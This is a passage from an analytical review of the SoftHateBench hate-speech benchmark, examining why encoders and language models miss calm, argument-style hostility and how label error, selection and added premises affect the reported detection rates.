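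Three of the tested language models also helped create the soft items. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were among the models that scored the candidate arguments. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) uses the term self-bias for the possibility that a test favours the model that generated it. The bias can also lower a model's score. *Silencer* (2025) attributes self-bias in generated tests to a combination of causes, and finds that some models do worse on model-written tests than their ability would suggest.

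DeepSeek-V3.1 shows no sign of an advantage. It flagged 36% of the base items, while the other five general-purpose models averaged 66%. It may even be at a disadvantage, if it generated only arguments that it tends to classify as acceptable. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B had the two highest base detection rates of all 12 systems. The scoring favoured arguments that were easy for these two models to follow, which might have made the hostile conclusion easier for them to detect. But Gemma-3-4B also had the highest rate on the hard posts, so it may just flag more content overall.

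Li recommends reporting panel members separately from other systems, and Su and colleagues' published scores make this possible. The rows below overlap.

| Systems | Hard | Base | Coded-group | Veiled | Drop to base | Drop to veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% | 33 points | 56 points |
| Six on the selection panel | 75.3% | 38.1% | 33.5% | 16.1% | 37 points | 59 points |
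| Six not on the panel | 78.4% | 48.9% | 32.3% | 26.3% | 30 points | 52 points |
| Four with no part in selecting, writing or scoring | 72.5% | 46.0% | 29.7% | 22.7% | 27 points | 50 points |

The panel members' drops to the base and veiled tiers are about seven points larger than the outsiders', but this difference is not an estimate of the own-vote effect. Larger drops would fit with the panel members' own votes having helped them on the hard posts, yet they did not score higher on those posts than the outsiders did. The two groups also contain different kinds of system. Five of the six outsiders are general-purpose language models, while the panel members are mostly encoders and safety models.

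The last row is more informative because it covers only models that had no role in making the test. These are GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and one of the encoders, and their average still falls by 27 points on the base tier and 50 on the veiled tier, so direct involvement in making the test can't be the main cause of the drop. However, these four took the same test as the others, with hard posts that detectors find easy and soft items that had passed a filter. Separating the scores doesn't correct for either of these.

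### Correcting for items that are not hostile

Some of the recorded misses are soft texts in which most of the human annotators found no hostile standpoint. Counting these as misses makes the systems look worse than they are. This effect grows from tier to tier because the share of such texts rises from 15% on the base tier to 36% on the veiled tier.

Let $v$ be the share of items in a tier that are valid, meaning that they really do convey a hostile standpoint. The reported detection rate $r$ mixes the rate $t$ on valid items with the rate $g$ on invalid ones:

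$$r = v\,t + (1 - v)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{r - (1 - v)\,g}{v}$$

If the systems never flag an invalid item, $g$ is zero, and the corrected rate is the reported rate divided by the valid share.

| Tier | Valid share | Reported rate | Rate on valid items if $g = 0$ | Drop if $g = 0$ | Rate on valid items if $g = r/2$ | Drop if $g = r/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85% | 43.5% | 51% | 26 points | 47% | 29 points |
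| Coded-group | 76% | 32.9% | 43% | 34 points | 38% | 39 points |
| Veiled | 64% | 21.2% | 33% | 44 points | 27% | 50 points |

Label error could therefore account for up to about 12 of the 56 points on the veiled tier. This upper limit assumes that the systems pass every invalid text. They probably flag some, since these texts come from the same process as the valid ones and mention the same groups and accusations. If the systems flagged invalid texts half as often as they flagged the tier as a whole, the veiled drop would be 50 points. If they flagged both kinds equally often, no correction would be needed. Su and colleagues could settle this by reporting detection rates separately for the valid and invalid texts among the 1,500 that the annotators read.

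The calculation also treats the majority view of three annotators as correct and assumes that the 500 sets they read are typical of all 4,745. The second assumption adds little uncertainty. The 95% interval for the valid share of the veiled tier is about 60% to 68%, which puts the corrected rate between 31% and 36%. A different panel of readers might disagree with this one by more than that, particularly on texts about politics.

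Finally, the correction assumes that every hard post is hateful. The detector vote makes this more plausible, but the annotators who checked the soft texts did not check the hard ones in the same way. If 5% of the hard posts were harmless and the systems passed them all, the detection rate on the remaining hard posts would be about 81%, and every drop would grow by four points.

The filter may cause some of the label errors. Phang and colleagues found that filtering left a higher share of items on which human annotators disagreed, and that stronger filter models raised this share further, while agreement was high on the items removed at the start. A filter that excludes any argument an encoder classifies as hateful could likewise leave a higher share of texts in which people also see no hostility. If so, the effects of filtering and label error overlap, and adding separate corrections for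 them would count some items twice.

### What the corrections leave unexplained

After the label correction with $g = 0$, the four systems that had no part in making the test still show drops of 18 points on the base tier, 33 on the coded-group tier and 37 on the veiled tier. These are rough figures from only four systems, one of which detects hardly anything. The largest remaining uncertainty in them is how many hard posts the systems would have flagged without the vote.

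The earlier bounds put the panel's detection rate on the pool of posts before the vote between 34% and 81%. The corrected average for the base tier is 51%, well inside that range. So if the panel and the tested systems are about equally capable, the selection of hard posts could in principle explain the whole base drop. The corrected average for the veiled tier is 33%, just below the range. The panel's rate would be as low as 34% only if it had flagged none of the 18,658 rejected posts, which isn't believable. Selection and label error together therefore can't explain all of the veiled drop, although the soft filter and the polished prose of the machine-written texts may still contribute.

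Other tests make it unlikely that selection explains everything on the base tier either. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, describes a 2020 experiment in which people had labelled posts as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or neither. The best model correctly labelled 50.9% of the explicit posts but only 9.8% of the implicit ones. This 41-point gap appeared without a detector vote like SoftHateBench's, which favours explicit posts. But the two sets of posts were not matched, and the model had to choose among all three labels, so labelling an implicit post as explicitly abusive also counted as a failure. The annotators disagreed mainly about whether a post was implicitly abusive or not abusive at all.

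*ImpScore* (2024) replaces the two categories with a scale, using a model trained on about 112,000 pairs of sentences to score how indirectly a sentence conveys its meaning. The paper sorts hateful sentences from existing datasets into eight bands by score and tests GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's moderation service on them. In two datasets, one of them ToxiGen, detection fell steadily as the sentences became more indirect. In a third, the two language models improved in the most indirect band, where the sentences were very similar to one another. All three systems are now old. Label errors may also account for some of the decline, because the datasets probably mislabel the most indirect sentences most often.

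Both results concern implicit hate in general, most of which SoftHateBench would count as hard hate. They support the idea that indirect hostility is harder to detect, but they don't isolate the effect of turning it into an argument.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the design needed to measure the drop. They took 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets, had GPT-4 reword them to make the hostility implicit, and asked people to check that the meaning had survived. Only 375 rewordings passed, which suggests that automatic rewriting often changes more than the style. They don't mention using a detector to filter either version. Two older detectors, trained only on explicit hate, scored 0.55 and 0.56 on the reworded tweets, on a scale that accounts for both misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues' own system scored 0.76. They don't give scores for the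 original tweets, so the drop can't be calculated.

To avoid these problems, a test would need people to choose the hard posts without seeing how any detector had classified them. Human writers, or a model not under test, would write the soft versions, and people, rather than a filter, would check them for open abuse. The same annotators would then judge whether both versions were hostile and whether they supported the same standpoint. About 500 such pairs would be enough to measure one system's drop to within five or six points.

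Researchers could also check the drop using existing posts. They could draw a random sample from the 35,084 posts as they stood before the vote, have people confirm which ones are hateful, and run the same 12 systems on those. If the average detection rate were 60% instead of 76.8%, the drop on every soft tier would shrink by about 17 points. The 155 real posts from X could provide a similar check on the soft tiers, though with a margin of error of about eight points for each system.

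## Encoder-based detectors and the test for reliance on surface words

Encoder-based detectors lose the largest share of their detection rate of the three kinds of system in SoftHateBench when hostility is expressed as an argument. Su and colleagues tested three of these detectors as published, without further training.

| Encoder | Hard | Base | Coded-group | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 17.0% |
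| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top-scoring encoder's name is misleading, because the model starts from ordinary English BERT rather than from HateBERT, according to its own page, IMSyPP's *Hate Speech Classifier for Social Media Content in English Language*. Its developers trained it on 103,190 YouTube comments to sort text into four classes: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. Su and colleagues don't say which classes they counted as hateful, and including "inappropriate" would raise the model's rates on every tier. Still, it flagged slightly more of the base items than DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger language model, and clearly more than two of the three safety models.

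Su and colleagues attribute HateRoBERTa to a 2021 project that produced the DynaHate dataset. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators in that project wrote posts to trick a detector, for instance by changing a few words so that a hateful post became harmless or the reverse. The team then added the posts that fooled the detector to the training data. Despite this training, HateRoBERTa flagged only about one in eight base items and one in thirty veiled items.

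### An encoder without a trained classifier

The GroNLP row is probably a mistake in the set-up. HateBERT is a version of BERT that its developers trained further on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities. The training task was to predict hidden words, and the posts were not labelled as hateful or not. Caselli, Basile and colleagues list it as a "fill-mask" model on *hateBERT*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and keep the versions trained to classify text on a different site.

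The Hugging Face version therefore has no trained final layer to produce a score. If someone loads it as a classifier, the standard software fills the missing layer with random weights and prints a warning. The model then produces scores that are unrelated to hate.

The results fit this explanation. This encoder flagged 37% of the hard posts about women but 11% of those about gay and lesbian people, while the other two flagged between 84% and 94% of both. It flagged none of the soft items. This could easily happen with random weights, because one language model wrote all of these items in a similar style, so they may all have landed on the same side of the threshold. HateBERT does much better with proper training. In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), it recognised 85% of explicit hate and 38% of implicit hate after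 training on labelled posts.

Su and colleagues say that all three encoders were trained on annotated hate speech, but also that they used the official Hugging Face versions. Unless they loaded one of the separate classifiers, the row measures nothing and the averages should exclude it.

| Systems | Hard | Base | Coded-group | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, as published | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
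| 11, without HateBERT (GroNLP) | 81.6% | 47.4% | 35.9% | 23.1% |
| The two remaining encoders | 73.4% | 25.2% | 17.0% | 10.2% |
| The nine language models and safety models | 83.4% | 52.4% | 40.1% | 26.0% |

Without this row, the average drop from hard posts to the veiled tier grows from 56 to 58 points. The change is larger among the four systems that had no part in making the test, because this encoder is one of those four. The other three average 88.4% on hard posts, 61.3% on base items and 30.3% on veiled ones. Their drop to the base tier is still 27 points, but their drop to the veiled tier is 58 points, compared with 50 for all four.

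### Why a detector would learn words

Su and colleagues think that encoders fail on soft hate speech because they rely on surface cues, such as insulting words, rather than the argument. The way researchers collect training data would naturally lead to this. Ocampo and colleagues note that nearly all corpora of online hate come from keyword searches, mostly for negative words, so the searches mainly find posts that contain those words.

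To collect more examples of implicit hate, Ocampo and colleagues combined and relabelled messages from seven datasets that depend less on keywords. Even so, only 1,238 of the 29,116 messages were implicit hate (4% of the total and 11% of the hateful messages). Implicit hate made up 15% of the hateful messages from a white supremacist forum, but only 3% of those from HatEval, a Twitter dataset collected partly by keyword.

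These shares depend on how annotators separate implicit from explicit hate. Ocampo and colleagues took 617 messages that Latent Hatred had labelled implicit and reclassified more than half of them as explicit. Calm arguments must be rarer still, since most implicit hate relies on irony, stereotype or exaggeration. Ocampo and colleagues also used Meta's definition of hate speech, which excludes criticism of immigration policy. Annotators who follow it will mark many calm arguments against immigration as harmless, and a detector trained on those labels learns to let them through.

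A simple calculation shows what this imbalance does to a detector's scores. The training part of the combined dataset has 12,508 harmless messages, 7,007 explicit ones and 866 implicit ones. Suppose that a detector recognises every explicit message by its wording and cannot tell the others apart, so that it gives them all the same score $s$. Training usually minimises a penalty that grows as the scores move away from the labels. For $n$ messages of which $k$ are hateful, the penalty is

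$$L(s) = -k \log s - (n-k)\log(1-s)$$

and it is smallest when the score equals the hateful share:

$$s = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{866}{866 + 12{,}508} \approx 0.065$$

The detector would score every calm message 0.065, far below any usual threshold, and miss all the implicit hate. It would still label 96% of the training messages correctly, so its developers might not notice the problem.

Real detectors do better than this, because implicit messages differ somewhat from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary. The four models that Ocampo and colleagues trained correctly labelled between 80% and 88% of the explicit messages and between 37% and 42% of the implicit ones. These figures overstate the difference, because labelling an implicit message as explicit counted as a failure.

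### Changing the words and keeping the message

The make-up of the training data explains how detectors could come to rely on words, but it doesn't prove that they do. A direct test changes the words but not the message. SoftHateBench includes such a test, because its coded-group items differ from their base items only in the name of the group. When the name was replaced, the IMSyPP encoder made 20% fewer detections and HateRoBERTa 72% fewer. The share of items in which human readers could infer hostility fell by only about a tenth, from 85% to 76%. HateRoBERTa's few successes on soft hate speech therefore seem to have depended largely on the group's name, a cue that Hartmann and colleagues found commercial services using too.

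No one appears to have done the opposite experiment on these encoders, adding an insult to each base item to see whether they then flag it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, did something similar with AutoMod, a tool that screens chat on the live-streaming site Twitch and holds suspect messages for the channel's moderators to review. Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning. Outsiders can see which messages it holds and the category it assigns, but they don't know its training data, its thresholds or what type of model it is, so it may not be an encoder.

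Between December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla and colleagues set up channels that only they could see and had bots post messages from four corpora there. They set all the discrimination filters to the strictest level.

| Corpus | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (posts that every annotator found offensive) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Latent Hatred | 6% | 3% |
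| All four | 22% | 16% |

The overall rate of 22% depends on the mix of corpora, since about half of the hateful messages came from ToxiGen and Latent Hatred, the two sets of implicit hate speech. AutoMod flagged 6.8% of the messages from those two sets combined. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the result for ToxiGen, because Shukla and colleagues used only sentences that a RoBERTa-based classifier had scored as very probably toxic. This also means that an encoder had already picked out the ToxiGen sentences that AutoMod missed.

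They then chose 110 SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed, checked by hand that these were offensive but contained no slurs, and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110. Nothing else in the posts had changed, so the slurs must have made the difference.

This is strong evidence that a slur is enough to get a message flagged, but weaker evidence about how AutoMod handles everything else. A slur makes a message more hateful, so a careful human moderator would also be more likely to remove it. Some of the 110 messages may never have reached the machine-learning model. During the audit, some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the moderators' queue, and most of them contained particular slurs. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a fixed list of banned words removes these messages before they reach AutoMod. For hate about sex, sexuality and gender,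 this list seems to account for more than half of the messages caught. A system that combines a word list with a model could flag every message in the slur test even if the model ignored slurs.

They also found that 89.8% of the missed messages contained no profanity. This does not by itself show that the detectors rely on surface words, because most of the hateful messages in the two implicit corpora contained no profanity to begin with. A system that flagged messages at random would also miss mostly messages without profanity.

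The DynaHate result is better evidence. Annotators made many of DynaHate's posts by changing a few words to reverse the label, so its hateful and harmless posts share much of their vocabulary. AutoMod flagged 41% of both, which means its decisions on this corpus did not distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones. About 73% of the harmless posts it flagged contained profanity. One would expect these results from a system that responds mainly to individual words.

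Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a study from March 2026, edited profanity in both directions. They used HateCheck, a collection of short sentences that each test one ability of a detector, and ran Perspective API, several general-purpose language models and the safety model Llama Guard 3 on three kinds of edit:

- Replacing the profane word in a hateful sentence with a blank lowered detection for every system, and most of all for Perspective.
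- Replacing it with a tag that marked the spot as profanity did much less damage, so the systems seem to respond to profanity in general more than to particular words.
- Adding untargeted swearing to clean hateful sentences hardly changed the language models' decisions, though adding it to clean harmless sentences caused many false alarms.

Masking a word can also remove the hostility itself, for example when a slur is the only mention of the group. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked sentences may no longer count as hateful, which would make part of the drop correct behaviour. Adding profanity to hateful sentences may have had little effect because the models already flagged nearly all of them, leaving little room to improve. The three language models that Su and colleagues tried on HateCheck were right more than 92% of the time.

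Ye and colleagues also ran the systems on REACT, a set of posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans with separate labels for hate and profanity. Perspective detected 60% of the hateful posts with profanity and 13% of those without, a difference of 47 points. The difference was between 16 and 24 points for the language models and Llama Guard when the prompt contained no examples. Perspective flagged hardly any of the hateful Afrikaans posts, profane or not, which suggests that it cannot handle the language. On the Russian and Ukrainian posts, its difference was about 60 points. The profane and non-profane posts are different posts, not edited copies of each other, so the non-profane ones may be milder. But human annotators agreed on 92% of the non-profane hateful posts and 95% of the profane ones, so people found the two kinds about equally clear.

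Together, these experiments make it very likely that abusive words strongly influence several widely used systems. They provide less evidence about how the systems handle arguments, because the test messages without abusive words are mostly stereotypes, jokes and short hostile remarks. A detector could stop depending on profanity and still fail to follow an argument that uses crime figures to justify expelling a group.

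### Retraining on implicit hate

If encoders rely on words because they have seen too little implicit hate, more examples should help. Ocampo and colleagues tested this by generating 23,957 variants of their implicit training messages, for instance by swapping in synonyms or adding adverbs. This raised the implicit share of the training data from 4% to 56%. HateBERT's detection rate rose from 38% to 56% on implicit messages and fell only from 85% to 83% on explicit ones. Ordinary BERT improved more on implicit messages, from 37% to 61%, with just 748 extra messages made by translating originals into Russian and back, so the variety of examples may matter more than their number. Both models were still unreliable, and about half of the messages they labelled as implicit hate were something else.

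Cheremetiev and colleagues had more implicit hate to train on. They removed the explicit tweets from Latent Hatred, which left 5,460 implicitly hateful tweets and 13,206 harmless ones, and held some back for testing. BERTweet, a BERT-type model for tweets, detected 82% of the implicit hate in the test portion, with a false-alarm rate of 21%. AutoMod detected 6% of the implicit hate in a sample from the same corpus. A BERT-type encoder can therefore detect most implicit hate if it has trained on similar posts.

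The larger models in their study come from a newer family called embedding models. Developers train these to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, often starting from a large language model. Cheremetiev and colleagues added a small classifier to each and trained the whole system on labelled posts. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion parameters. On the Latent Hatred test, it detected 80% of the implicit hate with a false-alarm rate of 14%, a third lower than BERTweet's at nearly the same detection rate.

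Its advantage was much larger on corpora it had not been trained on. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the hateful and harmless classes each a score based on misses and false alarms, then averages the two scores. A perfect score is 100, and guessing gives about 50 when the classes are balanced. LAHN is an earlier method for detecting implicit hate, here built on the encoder RoBERTa.

| Detector | Trained on | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
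|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | Latent Hatred | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Latent Hatred | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| NV-Embed | Latent Hatred | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed | The corpus tested | 81.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

On Latent Hatred, the three detectors score within three points of one another. On the other corpora, LAHN's score falls by at least 16 points, and on DynaHate it does no better than guessing. LAHN probably learned the vocabulary and topics of American extremist accounts along with whatever it learned about hate. NV-Embed's score falls much less, and on ToxiGen it is within two points of what the model scores when trained on that corpus. Size alone doesn't explain the smaller drop, because Llama3-8B is slightly larger than NV-Embed and transfers about as badly as LAHN. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no sign in the published training details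 that the embedding models had already been trained on these corpora, though such details are rarely complete.

The ToxiGen result is encouraging for soft hate speech, since ToxiGen also consists of clean, machine-written sentences about groups. But the errors Cheremetiev and colleagues examined suggest that NV-Embed still uses shortcuts. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people. It was confident and correct about tweets that demanded deportation and harmless tweets that reported news or stated information. Its scores also depended on group names. "[Group] are stupid" scored between 0.53 and 0.69 depending on the group, while "They are stupid" scored 0.41, which would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

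These habits could lead a detector to pass or flag a calm argument without following its reasoning. The base version of the headscarf example reads like a news report, so a detector that treats statements of fact as harmless might pass it. The detector might equally flag it because of its topic, along with honest reporting on the same subject. Running the retrained detectors on the soft items and on harmless texts about the same groups would show which habit is stronger, but Cheremetiev and colleagues used only the four corpora in the table.

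Another approach gives the encoder information that the post leaves out. Cheremetiev and colleagues had a language model write a short background note on each tweet and fed it to the detector with the tweet, which raised BERTweet's macro-F1 by only 0.3 points. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* that BERT-type models struggle mainly when a post hides its target or depends on missing context. Their system first sorts each comment by what a reader would need to judge it. If the target is hidden, a language model writes an explanation as input for a BERT-based classifier. If the context is missing, a language model infers it and classifies the comment. Comments whose intent seems clear from the surface go straight to a BERT-based classifier.

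The calm comment about crime would probably go straight to that classifier. It names its target and makes sense without any background. It leaves out the step from its two claims to the conclusion that the town should expel [group].

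## General-purpose language models and the test for missing inference

A general-purpose language model might supply the step missing from the calm comment about crime, since it was trained on far more than labelled insults. Wang and colleagues' routing system provides some evidence for this. When they sent comments with an apparently clear surface meaning to GPT-4 instead of the small classifier, accuracy on those comments rose by about seven points on both English datasets. But those datasets are SBIC, which contains many jokes, and Latent Hatred. SoftHateBench tests arguments more directly.

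Su and colleagues gave six language models the same instruction. It told the model to act as a content moderator and flag any text that contained one of the following:

- hateful or discriminatory content about a protected or identifiable group
- threats, incitement or dehumanising slurs
- advocacy of exclusion, removal of rights or harm

The last item applies to the comment about crime only if the model infers the unstated conclusion. The model had to return only a label, so one that doesn't reason by default has to make that inference without writing out the argument first.

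### Six models on the four tiers

| Model | Hard | Base | Coded-group | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.8% | 64.6% | 40.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Average | 89.8% | 61.0% | 41.3% | 30.1% |

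These models did much better than the encoders on the base tier, but they missed about four in ten of its texts. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B came within about 12 points of the human annotators, most of whom could infer a hostile standpoint in 85% of the base texts. On the veiled tier, GPT-5-mini came closest, with 50% against the annotators' 64%. These comparisons only cover how many texts each flagged, and the models may have flagged different texts from the annotators.

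Model size doesn't explain the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.1 has roughly 200 times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, yet it flagged little more than half as many base items. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes) found similar disagreement among seven moderation systems, four of them general-purpose models, so how a post is classified depends heavily on which system the platform uses.

Flag rates also vary with the target of the argument. GPT-5-mini flagged 85% of the base items about gay and lesbian people, 69% of those about men and 20% of those about economic elites. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the figures were 51%, 8.5% and 0%. The percentages for elites seem to come from only about 30 items, but most of the models also flagged fewer of the hard posts about elites. An argument for punishing elites has the same parts as an argument for expelling migrants, so a model that can follow one should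 be able to follow the other. Some of the misses are therefore probably cases in which the model followed the argument and classified it as acceptable, as many people would for criticism of the rich.

Meta released Llama-3.2 in 2024, and the other five models date from 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them and may do considerably better on the same items. Hate-speech research tends to test older models, and several of the 2026 studies discussed below used models from 2024 or earlier.

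### Supplying the missing steps

The leading explanation of the drop for encoders is that they rely on surface words. For language models, Su and colleagues propose instead that the model recognises "the town should expel [group]" as hateful but fails to infer that conclusion from the two visible sentences.

They tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model judged every soft text in three forms: as written, with the unstated premise added, and with both the premise and the rule added. For the comment about crime, the premise is that [group] harm our community, and the rule is that people should control whatever causes harm. None of the three forms stated the standpoint.

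Detection rose with each added step for all three models on all three soft tiers, most of all on the veiled tier. Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0% of the veiled texts with neither step added, 92.4% with the premise, and 94.2% with both the premise and the rule. It had flagged 93.5% of the hard posts, so adding both steps eliminated the drop in detection between the hard posts and the veiled texts. Su and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly because inferential steps are missing, and that moderation systems should learn to reconstruct them.

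Qwen3-4B flagged 92.4% of the veiled texts even though the polite wording and disclaimers were still there, so these features alone don't stop the model from flagging a text. This makes it less likely that the model treats polished prose as harmless regardless of what accompanies it.

### An accusation added to the text

The premise "[Group] harm our community" is itself hostile. It is a blanket accusation against an identifiable group, which the first item in the instruction already covers, so a model could flag it without connecting it to anything else in the text. Su and colleagues may have turned each soft item into a hard one, in the benchmark's terms, and then found that the model detects hard hate speech, which the first column of the table had already shown.

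On the coded-group and veiled tiers, the premise may also have revealed the target, because it comes from the original argument, which names the group. Su and colleagues don't say whether they removed the name. Qwen3-4B's detection rate fell by 19 points when only the name changed, so restoring the name could account for part of the recovery.

The human evaluation gives a way to check how far the model was following the argument. Annotators thought that the argument held together in 73% of the veiled texts, taking the unstated parts into account. With the premise and the rule in front of it, Qwen3-4B flagged 94.2%. Even if it flagged every text with a coherent argument, it must also have flagged a large share of the others:

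$$\frac{94.2 - 73}{100 - 73} \approx 0.79$$

If the 500 texts the annotators read on this tier are typical, the model flagged at least 79% of the veiled texts whose argument did not hold together. It should have flagged far fewer if its verdicts depended on completing the argument, so it was much more likely responding to the accusation.

The small effect of the rule is harder to interpret. The rule leads from the premise to the standpoint, yet adding it raised detection by only 1.8 points. Perhaps the premise was enough for the model to detect the hostility without inferring the standpoint. But detection was already less than eight points from the maximum, so the rule could hardly have made a large difference.

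Philosophers of argument have known for decades about a more general problem with supplying premises. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) repeats the standard objection to reconstructing enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if these statements are true, so is the conclusion". A supplied premise that connects a text to a hostile standpoint is therefore weak evidence that the text was hostile.

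The headscarf example shows how this can go wrong. The base version's report of the bans supports excluding the women if the added premise is that respectable institutions only reject what is dangerous, but it supports condemning the institutions if the premise is that the state should not regulate religious dress. A moderator who receives only the first premise will naturally flag the text. In SoftHateBench, DeepSeek-V3.1 derived each premise from the hostile standpoint, so the models received only premises that supported it.

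Two of the three models in the experiment, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, had also helped score the candidate arguments. This probably matters less than the hostility of the premises, but it is another reason to repeat the experiment with models that were not used to make the benchmark.

### Controls for the experiment

Researchers could separate help with the argument from the effect of an open accusation fairly cheaply, since most of the material exists already.

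| What the model judges | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The premise without the text | If the model flags about 92% of the premises, the texts contributed almost nothing |
| The text with the rule but no premise | A rule such as "people should control whatever causes harm" accuses nobody, so a rise in detection would have to come from help with the argument |
| A harmless text with its own premise | If the model flags more of these too, it is reacting to any added claim about [group] |
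| A text with a premise that the model wrote itself | If detection rises on hostile texts but false alarms don't rise on harmless ones, completing the argument helps |

Su and colleagues could use their matched harmless texts for the third test. They made these the same way as the soft items but started from friendly standpoints, so each one should already have a premise and a rule. If the premise is that [group] strengthen the community, a good moderator will pass the text with that premise added as readily as the text alone.

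The last test matters most in practice, because nobody on a real platform gives the moderator the writer's premise. It also at least partly avoids the objection about added hostility, because the model would have drawn any accusation in the premise from the text.

The test needs harmless texts because a model can read hostility into those too. Given an honest report of crime figures, it might write "[group] harm our community" and then flag its own sentence. Suppose that having the model write out unstated premises raised detection on the veiled tier from 23% to 70%. If false alarms on matched harmless texts stayed at 5%, the model would be much better at telling the two kinds of text apart. If false alarms rose to 52%, flags would have increased by 47 points on both kinds, and the model would be no better at telling them apart.

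Knowing whether the verdict depends on the premise would also help. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to check a model's explanations, partly by masking the words that the explanation quotes and measuring how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. This works well for insults, which are usually only a few words long. It is less suited to arguments, because the hostility of a two-sentence argument may depend on both sentences, and an explanation that quotes the whole text scores zero on this part of the method. For soft hate speech, researchers could instead replace the model's premise with a harmless one and see whether the verdict changes.

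### Premises that the models write themselves

The closest existing experiment, *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024), predates SoftHateBench. It treats the detection of misogyny as a problem of argument, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "warrant" for the often unstated link between a reason and a claim. The researchers prompted a model to write out the implicit claim and warrants in a message, and then to decide whether the message was misogynistic.

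The test ran two small models on 1,120 Italian comments from Facebook and 2,409 English posts, nearly all from SBIC. The table compares detection rates with and without the written warrant. "With examples" means the prompt also contained some worked cases.

| Model | Italian, verdict only | Italian, warrant first | English, verdict only | English, warrant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 58.8% | 55.7% | 60.9% | 45.2% |
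| Llama3-8B, with examples | 73.8% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0% | 34.6% | 31.9% | 37.4% |
| Mistral-7B, with examples | 25.9% | 55.6% | 41.6% | 60.4% |

Writing the warrant lowered Llama's detection rate in every comparison and raised Mistral's in every comparison. Much of this effect may have little to do with how the models handle argument. Llama often refused to answer in English, and Muti and colleagues counted a refusal as a miss. In Italian, where Llama always answered, writing the warrant lowered its rate by only one to three points. Mistral tended to reply that it needed more context, which also counted as a miss, so asking it for a warrant may simply have led it to give a verdict.

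The warrants were often wrong. In a check of 150 messages per language, Muti and colleagues judged 35% of the Italian warrants and about half of the English warrants correct. About a third of the English errors came from taking a joke literally. Warrants and verdicts were also loosely connected, since a correct warrant sometimes preceded a wrong verdict and vice versa.

Requiring the model to reason sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, Llama classified an Italian comment calling a woman an anorexic liar as misogynistic when it gave only a verdict. When it had to reason, its output said that anorexia affects both men and women, and it classified the comment as not misogynistic. Muti and colleagues found the same shift from women to people in general in several of the cases they examined. A similar error with soft hate speech would be to accept the comment about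 crime on the grounds that every group includes some criminals.

These results give little support to the idea that models need only complete the argument, but the models were small and are now very old. The messages were also mostly taunts and jokes rather than reasoned cases for excluding anyone. Because every message in both datasets was misogynistic, the experiment cannot show whether writing a warrant causes false alarms.

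In the follow-up *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same Italian comments with background knowledge instead of asking for a premise. With English instructions, the model detected 77.1% from the comment alone and 89.1% when it also had the headline of the news article being commented on. The best set-up also retrieved passages from two books on misogyny and reached 92.3%.

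A headline is a promising addition, because a platform already has it and it doesn't add an accusation that the writer didn't make. On the English posts, though, the model detected 96.6% from the post alone. None of the retrieved sources improved that rate, and the passages from the books lowered it to 72.3%. Crescenzi and colleagues suggest that the Italian comments depend more on background because they refer to people and events in the news. The calm comment about crime needs no background, so extra knowledge would probably do little to help a model detect it.

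The 96.6% is puzzling because a slightly older Llama had detected 60.9% of nearly the same posts two years earlier. This difference is larger than any effect of warrants or background on Llama in either study. The newer set-up may interpret the posts more accurately, refuse less often or flag almost everything. The test included no harmless posts, so there is no way to tell which of these explains the increase.

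### Reasoning before answering

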